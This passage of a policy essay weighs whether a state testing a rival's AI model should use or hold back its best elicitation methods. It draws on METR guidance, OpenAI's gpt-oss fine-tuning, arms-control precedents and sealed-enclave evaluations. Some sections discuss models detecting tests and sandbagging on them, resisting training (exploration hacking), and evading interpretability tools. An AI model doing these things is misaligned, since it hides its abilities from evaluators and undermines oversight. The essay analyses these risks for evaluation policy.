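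Parts of Redwood's argument apply poorly to a rival's model. Redwood wrote for developers who distrust their own models but trust themselves, whereas a rival developer could train its model to fail only on the tasks a foreign tester is likely to use. Redwood also thought that the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. That judgement is now out of date. Ferrara cites a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro detected tests with an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use 83% of the time. A model has to recognise a test before it can selectively sandbag on it, though it may recognise a test without sandbagging. A model that its developer has trained to fail also doesn't need to devise that strategy itself.

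### METR's standard of moderate effort

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published guidelines on how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. METR wanted testers to measure what a model could do with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" without having to carry out all of that effort. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

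METR's testers begin with basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions and uses tools properly. They give it a command line, room to reason and the best scaffold available, and if they have several versions of the model or scaffold they use the one that scores highest. Then they run the model on a set of practice tasks and sort its failures into three categories:

| Failure | Example | What the tester does |
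|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes it even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it in either of these ways |

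The tester can stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure and either all the major kinds of failure or the top five causes, provided that new kinds emerge as it fixes the old ones. So "moderate" describes a procedure rather than an amount of money or time.

METR gave three reasons for doing this work: an attacker might modify the model, some users will find clever prompts if millions of people use it, and a developer might tweak it to fail an evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes such tweaking harder. If a developer trained a model to give up early on hacking puzzles, for instance, the tester would fix it, because METR counts giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure. To work, the trick would have to look like a real limitation and withstand fine-tuning on similar tasks. METR's checks also make it harder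 to hide ability. A model that often fails easy tasks may have an elicitation problem, and one that scores much better on the practice tasks than on the test may have been fitted too closely to them.

When they finish, METR's testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR accepts that another team might still find a large improvement within a week by trying 100 strategies. But a state that held back a method it knew would double the score couldn't honestly make this declaration.

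A framework document from METR (2025) later set a stricter standard, calling for state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model. Outsiders have also begun to grade companies on their elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for showing that its elicitation would match the efforts of potential attackers, and suggested that the company specify how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

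### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI tried the strong version of this approach before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing time, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this system its "field-leading training stack".

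First, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it expert data. Part of this data came from OpenAI's o3 model, which inserted errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

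In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. Experts score roughly 20% on one set of questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level.

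In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks. Neither training on successful examples nor picking the best of several possible next steps raised the score by more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the model's earlier training was already meant to fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

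These results give mixed support to the case for the strongest methods. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and improving web browsing, and a competent outside team could do at least some of that without OpenAI's training system. But OpenAI could rule out a large hidden gain in hacking only by looking for one with good methods. Even then, the researchers thought they might not have reached the maximum, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. The approach also assumes that the model cooperates with the training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) used a simulated version of OpenAI's biology set-up to study models that don't cooperate.

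OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models in its comparison (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) as it had its own. The researchers said they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, and acknowledged that leaving out this step underestimated what the Chinese models could do at worst. The study therefore shows what a leading laboratory can draw out of its own model, but not out of a rival's.

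OpenAI kept the fine-tuned models to itself and published only a high-level description of the training. It showed outside reviewers more, including a detailed account of the training data and transcripts of earlier tests. METR (2025), one of those reviewers, made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those seven. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to the differences between a draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI also declined to share the exact thresholds at which it would call a model's biological abilities "High". So OpenAI could use its best methods and have experts check the work without publishing those methods. But it was testing its own model on its own machines, and its reviewers had signed a contract that a rival government would be unlikely to sign or keep.

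### Giving the method away on first use

The main objection to strong testing is that the tester may lose its best method by using it once. This objection is weak if the weights are public, because the tester can then publish as little as OpenAI did. It is strongest when the tester has to fine-tune a closed model on machines the rival controls.

Supporters can reply that missing a dangerous ability may do more harm than losing a lead. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point when it advises developers to test more models in depth if they are unsure, because missing a harmful capability "carries greater consequences than conducting additional testing". But the Forum is comparing a missed capability with extra testing, and a few weeks of extra work does much less harm than losing a technological advantage.

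A simple calculation shows what the reply needs. Let *p* be the chance that the strong method finds a dangerous ability that a weaker one would miss, and *c* the chance that knowing about it lets the tester prevent the harm. Let *L* be the size of that harm, *q* the chance that the rival learns the method from the test, and *D* the cost of its doing so. The strong method is worth using if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *q* × *D*.

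If *p* is 10% and *c* and *q* are both 50%, the harm has to be more than ten times as bad as losing the method. That seems plausible for an attack that shuts down a national power grid, if the rival would have found the method within months anyway. It is much less plausible for an ability that helps criminals write slightly better phishing emails.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the test creates some of the danger it measures. In the opening example, the model solves 60 tasks only with the tester's unpublished method. If the rival has nothing comparable, its engineers may reach only 35 for now, and a test that shows them the method could take them to 60. Redwood's human-bounding argument requires testers to be at least as good as the attackers, but not better. However, the tester doesn't know how good the rival's engineers are.

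People who want to test a closed model with the strongest methods must assume that the rival has comparable methods or will soon, and that the tester's government would act differently if it knew the higher score those methods would produce. People who object must assume that the rival wouldn't find the methods on its own for a long time, and that the tester can plan safely without knowing what the methods would have revealed.

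## The case for holding back the best methods

A tester that holds back its best methods can repeat the test with them later, but it can't make a method secret again once a rival has seen it. A new training method might help its owner for a year or two, while a test score describes a single model, which its developer may replace within six months. Using the method to test a rival's closed model could therefore mean giving up a longer advantage for a shorter one.

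The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which a state can test without the rival watching.

### How a test method becomes a training method

Many techniques that bring out a model's abilities can also add to them. A tester that samples many attempts at each of a set of hacking tasks, and uses a program to identify the ones that work, ends up with a collection of solutions as well as a score. A developer can train the model on those solutions until it solves many of the tasks at the first attempt, and then do the same with harder tasks.

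A good scaffold is useful to a developer for the same reason. If it gets a model to check its work and recover from mistakes, the developer can save the successful attempts and train the next model on them. That model may then check its work without the scaffold. A fine-tuning method doesn't need this step, which is why OpenAI could test gpt-oss with the system that trains its own models.

The rival also has plenty of time to work out what it saw. Daley (2026) warned in *Proving the Negative* that a monitored state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data "using tomorrow's systems". A tester has the same problem with the logs it leaves on a rival's servers. Even if the rival's engineers can't reconstruct a method today, their AI agents may be able to do so easily next year.

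A tester that holds back its best methods gets a looser upper bound on what the rival's model can do. In the opening example, it would have to tell its government that the model can solve at least 30 of the 100 tasks and perhaps as many as 60. That range may be good enough if the government would strengthen the defences of its power grid at 30 just as it would at 60. But if the government would act only above 50, the tester has withheld information the government needs to decide.

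Governments have made this kind of judgement before. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections gave opportunities for spying. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

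### When states reveal a secret capability

Some military capabilities stop working once an enemy knows about them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied how states manage these capabilities in peacetime, when revealing one might impress a rival but also help the rival counter it. They found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and the adversary would struggle to develop countermeasures.

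An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives Cold War examples of both concealing and revealing a capability. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with the Soviet military's command systems. The programme depended on weaknesses that the Soviets could have fixed fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. This disclosure put less at risk because the United States had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet air defence's procedures and encryption would have been expensive and slow.

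The United States also tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret. When a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their tracking ability.

Elicitation adds a danger that these examples mostly lack. The Soviets wanted to stop the Americans from tracking their submarines, whereas a rival that sees a good training method will want to use it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, took up this subject, the risk of technological diffusion, in an exchange about Green and Long's argument. A tester therefore has to consider what the rival would gain by copying a method as well as whether the rival could defeat it. The answers differ a good deal between methods:

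| Method | Could the tester replace it? | Could the rival defeat it? | What would the rival gain by copying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, within days | Yes, easily | Very little |
| Repeated sampling with public tools and scaffolds | Yes | Only by restricting access | Almost nothing |
| An unusually good private scaffold | With months of work | With difficulty | Better products and training data |
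| Standard fine-tuning | Yes | With difficulty | Mainly the tester's data |
| An unpublished training method | Probably not soon | With difficulty | Better models |
| An interpretability tool that detects hidden abilities | Perhaps not | Yes, by training models to evade it | Little |
| The tester's own AI agents | Yes, with a public model | Only by restricting access | Output to train on |

If a state considered only Green and Long's two variables, it might reveal an unpublished training method, because the rival would struggle to make a model that resists it. The reason to hide the method is that the rival could copy it. The interpretability tool is more like CANOPY WING, because the rival could easily make it useless.

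Prompts, standard fine-tuning and public scaffolds don't need much protection, so a state can run a competent test with them while holding back its best methods. This is a large part of the view's appeal. Only a few methods are worth hiding, and the tester loses only the extra accuracy they would have added.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

If a test is part of an agreement, revealing too much may prevent the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states spend so much on weapons when most would be better off agreeing to limit them. They answered that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and that for many weapons no level of monitoring does both.

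In their model, one state may secretly try to arm while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let *V* be the value that a deal creates for the two states together, *W* the gain from arming successfully rather than being punished for cheating, and *k* the cost of trying. Ignoring the discount on future gains, the arming state can be trusted to comply only if

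[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *V* ≥ λ × *W* − *k*.

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of λ = 10%, *V* = 10, *W* = 60 and *k* = 1, the monitor needs at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. If *W* is 30, an 11% chance is enough.

Weaker elicitation lowers τ, because a tester that misses an ability will also miss a breach of any agreement that limits it. But monitoring needs to be only good enough for the temptation to cheat, which helps the case for holding back. Coe and Vaynman give the example that a state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because cheating would change the balance of power more. By the same reasoning, a weak test might be enough for an agreement about models that write phishing emails,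 but much too weak for one about models that can design a pathogen.

The second condition in the model limits monitoring. If inspections gave the monitor a large enough military advantage, it would do better to break the deal and attack or build more weapons, so the other state would refuse to admit the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses.

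In these cases the secrets belonged to the inspected state. The model does not account for a monitor that reveals its own secrets by monitoring. Testing an AI model adds that problem, so elicitation is limited both by how much access the tested side will grant and by how much skill the tester will show. An agreement is possible only if a test within both limits can still detect enough cheating.

The Iraqi case also shows a danger of weak monitoring. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its programmes, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. American intelligence agencies attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment. A tester that knows its methods are weak could reason the same way and treat a harmless model as a dangerous one.

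### Three precedents from arms control

Arms control agreements have often limited how closely inspectors could look. The limits mostly protected the inspected side.

The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It set a maximum resolution of 30 centimetres, slightly less detailed than the 25-centimetre images available from commercial satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That limit protected the state being observed. A member could add new technology to its aircraft only if the treaty's consultative commission certified it and it was commercially available to all members. This rule kept members from facing sensors they couldn't buy themselves. Whether or not the negotiators intended this, it also protected the observing state's secrets,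 because that state never had to bring its most advanced sensors.

Chemical weapons inspectors can limit their analysis in a different way. They may separate a sample into its compounds and record each one's mass spectrum, a pattern that works much like a fingerprint. Software then compares these spectra with those of known chemicals. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), its inspectors can use large general libraries of spectra unless they are working in "restricted" mode, when they rely on the OPCW's own database. At one count, that database held validated data for more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals, those listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

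Restricted analysis protects the inspected company, because the inspectors don't identify the other ingredients in its products. But it can miss a dangerous chemical that isn't in the database, and the OPCW has acknowledged a need for data on relevant unscheduled chemicals. A test of an AI model that covered only an agreed list of abilities could likewise miss a dangerous ability that isn't on the list.

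Measurements in the Black Sea experiment of July 1989 revealed something about both the weapon and the people measuring it. American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, joined Soviet scientists aboard the cruiser *Slava*, which carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile. The Americans held a germanium detector against the missile's launch tube. Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so the detector could identify uranium and plutonium in the warhead. The Soviets used their own detectors, including a helicopter-mounted neutron detector that picked up the warhead from tens of metres away.

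The gamma-ray readings put Soviet warhead secrets at risk. The Americans learned from the helicopter flight that the Soviets could find at least some nuclear weapons on ships from the air. Engineers later designed "information barriers", which process the readings inside a closed device and display only a simple answer, such as whether an object has the expected features of a warhead. These barriers protect the warhead's design but do much less to hide how good the detector is, since the warhead's owner will want to examine the equipment before allowing it near the weapon.

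The Black Sea experiment is therefore the closest of the three precedents to the tester's dilemma, but scientists ran it to show what verification could do. None of the three is a clear case of an inspector using worse equipment to keep a rival from learning about better equipment.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers recent evidence that AI companies treat their methods as worth hiding. METR examined how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

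Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), quotes METR's summary of the material. It included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz noted that the missing parts included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

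METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) had already explained that the company couldn't share everything with the public because some information might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic preferred to show this material to evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

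METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside four participating companies, including Anthropic, might act against their developers' wishes. In that report, by contrast, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Perhaps companies find it easier to publish evidence about what their models might do than about how they make progress, though two reports are too few to establish a pattern.

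The redactions protected the secrets of Anthropic, the tested party, rather than METR's. Anthropic, a leading developer, thought details of its research could speed up its competitors and was willing to publish a weaker case to keep them private. An unpublished fine-tuning method would be that kind of detail, whichever side owned it. The episode therefore supports the premise behind a tester hiding its own methods, though it doesn't directly support the practice.

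### False reassurance

If a tester holds back its best methods and reports 30 when it could have measured 60, its own government may feel safer than it should. To guard against this, the tester can warn the government that 30 is a lower bound and add a safety margin, although choosing the margin is difficult.

Secrecy makes this reply less convincing, because the people who read the result may not know that a stronger method exists. Green and Long write that the Pentagon restricts its most sensitive projects to "special access programs". Many players in classified war games know nothing about these projects, and one American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they exist and will work. A government that treated its best elicitation method this way could leave its defence planners seeing the 30 without knowing why anyone would worry about 60.

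Green and Long recommend a single committee to oversee secret capabilities, with full-time staff who have broad access to the programmes. For elicitation, this would mean giving a few people both the test result and the details of the withheld method. They could then raise the upper bound without telling the planners why. This seems workable in a government that already handles classified tests, but it needs officials who understand elicitation well, and few do.

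A withheld method may also be worse than its owner thinks. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) objected that a secret weapon is likely to underperform if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A state can practise elicitation on its own models and on open-weight ones from the rival's country. But techniques often transfer poorly between models, so the state could save a method for an emergency and then discover that it doesn't work on the rival's best closed model.

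### A rival that discounts the findings

The tester may also need to convince the rival. Suppose an agreement restricts any model that solves more than 40 of the hundred tasks. The tester measures 30 with ordinary methods but believes, based on work with its own models, that the true figure is about 60. If it asks for restrictions and refuses to explain its belief, the rival will probably suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor. Green and Long make the same point about weapons, arguing that others are unlikely to believe a state that claims a secret capability without demonstrating it.

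Companies face this problem too. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes the company crediting the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. Anthropic said its interviews with the people involved were the most direct evidence it had, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", so readers had to decide how far to trust the company.

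A state can sometimes show that it has a capability without revealing how it works. Green and Long recount that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them misleading technical information. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes agrees that a state can keep the technical details to itself, so it doesn't have to choose between hiding a capability and revealing everything about it.

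A tester could try this by handing over a result, such as a working attack on a piece of software. The rival could run the attack and see that it worked, but couldn't tell whether its own model or the tester's had written it. Repeating the test in front of the rival's engineers would expose the method. Copying the deception would be worse, since a tester caught lying about one test would struggle to be believed about the next. Coe and Vaynman cite research on a similar problem in arms control, where publishing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect.

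The tester can avoid some of these disputes by relying on ordinary methods whenever they are enough to take the model past 40. It can then publish everything, and the rival can check it. The dispute arises only when the model needs the secret method to pass 40, which is also when the tester has most reason to use it. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could examine such sensitive evidence, then publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty while protecting the methods. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on who sits on the panel and how it protects what it learns.

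## The case for hiding strong methods inside a sealed test

If the rival couldn't watch the test, a tester could use its best method without revealing it. In a sealed test, the rival's model and the tester's method run together inside a protected computer that neither side can look into, and only the result comes out. If this worked perfectly, the tester in the opening example could use its unpublished training method on a closed model, measure 60 instead of 30, and keep the method secret.

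The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States and China shouldn't tell each other how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. A sealed test might let each country use such prompts on the other's models without explaining them.

### Protected chips and signed proofs

Most designs for sealed tests rely on a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs code shielded from the machine's owner. The owner of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt whatever the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. An owner who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only encrypted data.

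Both sides also need to know what is running inside the enclave. They learn this through attestation, a signed proof of which code and model the enclave has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then signs the hash with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each side sends in its secrets only if the hash matches the one it expects.

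A hash of the model's weights can show that the developer later deploys the same model that was tested, as long as the deployed model also runs on hardware that can attest to its weights. The developer could still have a better model that it never declared, which the hash would not reveal.

A hash also doesn't show what a program does, so somebody has to read the program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires load a short public program into an enclave, check its hash, send in their balances and learn who has more. This works because both can read the program, but in a test of a rival's model, the program itself may be the secret.

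A zero-knowledge proof lets one side run a calculation on its private data and prove mathematically that the result is right, without showing the other side the data. Lawfare has suggested that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation of this general kind to verify an AI treaty. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

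But these proofs protect the side that runs the calculation. A developer that wants to prove its model solved 30 tasks has to run the test itself, so it needs the tester's tasks and code. The proofs are also slow. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system as orders of magnitude slower than alternatives. An enclave is therefore more useful to a tester with a secret method.

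### The seven steps

Trask, Messing and colleagues divide a sealed test into seven steps. A state testing a rival's model on a hundred hacking tasks would go through them like this:

1. The tested side prepares its model's weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares its tasks, its elicitation method and its scoring code.
2. One side supplies the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it one privilege, which is that it can switch the enclave off.
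3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
4. Each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a toy model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, so that the other side can write code that fits.
5. Both sides upload the real model, tasks and code, and black out any parts of the code they want to hide.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
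7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

A hostile host could abuse even the power to switch the enclave off, for example by stopping any test that ran longer than usual.

Schnabl and colleagues limit what leaves the enclave by running the test code in its own sandbox and releasing only a single overall result. The enclave then publishes a signed record that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Neither side could later claim that the test had used a different model, but the record would reveal nothing about the questions.

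### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a sealed test in 2024 with the UK's AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its unreleased models. AISI provided five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

The evaluation ran in under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). The partners' own account, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. The enclave took 71 seconds of that to receive the model and questions, run the test and return the results.

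The set-up hid AISI's questions from Anthropic, but not its method. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic had access to the code that fed the questions to the model, and that both sides had to approve and sign all the code. That hardly matters for a simple list of questions, because the code contains nothing worth stealing. But if AISI had brought a new scaffold or training method, Anthropic could have read it. The trial is therefore good evidence that two organisations can agree on a sealed test, but it doesn't show that a tester can hide how it elicits capabilities. AISI could also see the model's architecture, which a real developer would want to hide.

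Two years later, Google put real secrets into an enclave. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's small proprietary models. One tester, the American AI auditing research institute AVERI, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and that the testers couldn't see the weights.

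This time the tester had to accept code it couldn't read. Gemini ran on some of Google's proprietary software, and the team decided rewriting it with open-source parts would take too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google also owned the cloud that hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI risked a set of prompts with a partner it had reason to trust. A state with a secret training method would risk much more, and under the same arrangement its rival would sign and verify the attestation for the rival's own machine.

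### Code that neither side wants to show

An enclave protects both sides from the machine's owner, but they still disagree about code that accesses the weights. The tested side wants to inspect that code, while the tester wants to keep it secret.

Trask and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise. Most AI code consists of basic operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, which come from public software libraries. The two sides agree on a list of operations that can't send data out of the enclave. The tester then blacks out its code, and a checking tool confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from the list. The rival would know that the code can't send the model's weights anywhere, without knowing what the code does.

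This should stop a straightforward theft, but hidden code could still smuggle information out in the result. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, so copying it out through scores would take more than a trillion tests. But the hidden code could look up the answers to several yes-or-no questions about how the rival designed its model and encode them in a single score. Reporting only a pass or a fail would cut this to one bit per test, and the two sides could also agree on a maximum number of tests.

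The tested side also has to worry that the score is false. If it can't read the code, it can't easily tell whether its own model solved the 60 tasks or the hidden package contained the answers, or a second model that did the work. As a control, it could ask for the same package to be run on an old public model that both sides know can't do the tasks. If that model also scores 60, the ability came from the package. The control is less helpful for fine-tuning, which can add an ability as well as reveal one, so the tested side could argue that its model was harmless until the tester trained it.

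A trusted third party, like the panel Daley proposed for sensitive evidence, could read the code for both sides. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, but expect political difficulties because the developer would have to give up some control. The intermediary might even be an AI system. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that two states build together. It would experiment on the model, fine-tune it and report only a conclusion that reveals no secrets. But the bot would contain only the methods that both states were willing to share, unless the tester could secretly add others, which would bring back the argument over hidden code.

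Even a perfect seal would not hide the tester's skill if the rival saw the score. If the rival's own engineers had reached only 35, they would learn from a score of 60 that a much better method exists. They would learn less from a pass/fail result, since "above 40" could mean 41 or 90, but they would still know that the tester had beaten them. The enclave could send the result to the tester alone, which would be enough for planning its own defences but not for enforcing an agreement, because the rival would have to take the tester's word for the score.

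### What each method would need

Prompts are the easiest method to seal. They are data rather than code, so the tested side has little reason to inspect them, and the 2026 pilot already protected some. They need hardly any extra computing. The tester can also read the model's answers, as AVERI's staff did, because an ordinary customer would see answers too.

A scaffold is harder to run inside a sealed enclave because it usually needs something to act on. A hacking scaffold can't send its commands over the internet, because they might carry the model's secrets out, so the tester would have to put the whole simulated network inside the enclave. A scaffold that searches the web would need a stored copy of the pages it might look up.

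Scaffolds also use a great deal of text. Schnabl and colleagues built an enclave that ran a small model on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. At those speeds, an attempt that used Kimi K3's full budget of 100 million tokens would take more than 20 months in the enclave, compared with about six days on the unprotected chip. Newer enclaves on AI chips have solved most of this problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, although Schnabl and colleagues had expected running a model in such an enclave to take about five times as long or cost about five times as much.

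Running time is also a clue to the method. If a test normally takes one hour and the sealed version takes 20, the host may guess that the tester samples about 20 attempts per task. To hide this, the two sides could fix the running time in advance and have the enclave do useless work until the time is up. Every test would then use as much computing time as the longest run the tester might need.

Fine-tuning needs far more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 25 H100 chips just to hold its weights. Fine-tuning all its parameters in the usual way takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 200 chips, not counting the memory needed to process the training text. The 2026 pilot used one chip, and Trask and colleagues call larger clusters their next milestone. Methods that change only a small part of the model need fewer chips, but the tester would still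 have to reveal how many it wanted.

Large clusters also leak more information. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could give away proprietary information about a model. That timing might also reveal something about a training method. Scher and Thiergart report that earlier attempts to infer what chips are doing from measurements like power draw and network traffic have been effective. A host could therefore probably tell that the tester was training the model rather than questioning it, and perhaps for how long, but would find it much harder to learn how the method works from these signals.

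The fine-tuned copy must then be erased, which an enclave does fairly well. If the approved software never saves the copy elsewhere, the copy becomes unreadable when the chip destroys its memory key. For extra assurance, the tester could fill the machine's entire memory with random data and ask for all of it back. If the machine returns everything, it has no room left for the copy, provided the tester knows how much memory the machine has.

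Sealed tests are most useful for interpretability tools, because a rival that saw such a tool could learn to evade it. But these tools also require the most from the tested side. They read a model's internal activity, so their designers have to know roughly how the model is built, which the developer may consider a secret. Trask and colleagues said they were working on ways to test a model without revealing its architecture. The tester also has to train the tool to interpret that particular model's activity, which means collecting the activity and doing the training inside the sealed test.

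A testing tool is difficult to debug without seeing what happens inside the enclave. A tester who gets back only a score can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tool had a bug. If the enclave also released records of the model's internal activity, the tester could fix the bug, but the tested side would be revealing what it wanted to protect. The tester could instead send in an AI agent to make the corrections inside the enclave, but it would then have to protect the agent's weights too.

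### Who builds the machine

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the information barriers that hide a warhead's readings. Britain and Norway, which began a joint project on warhead verification in 2007, built one that shows a green or red light. Whichever country builds such a device could cheat the other. The warhead's owner worries that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is in front of it.

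The two countries could partly solve this by building several identical devices from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to pull apart. A builder who tampered with any of the devices would have a good chance of being caught.

This would be much harder with AI chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and very few companies can make anything like it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its published design as an unsolved problem. It also counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips.

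The enclaves in both trials used chips from American companies. A Chinese tester would have to trust that these companies wouldn't help Washington, and an American developer would have the same worry about loading its weights onto a Chinese chip. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, users have to trust the manufacturer for the closed-source lowest layers of a chip's software. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so whoever runs the machine can't use them to target one victim. That is more reassuring about a cloud company than about a government, which might persuade a manufacturer to supply a special batch.

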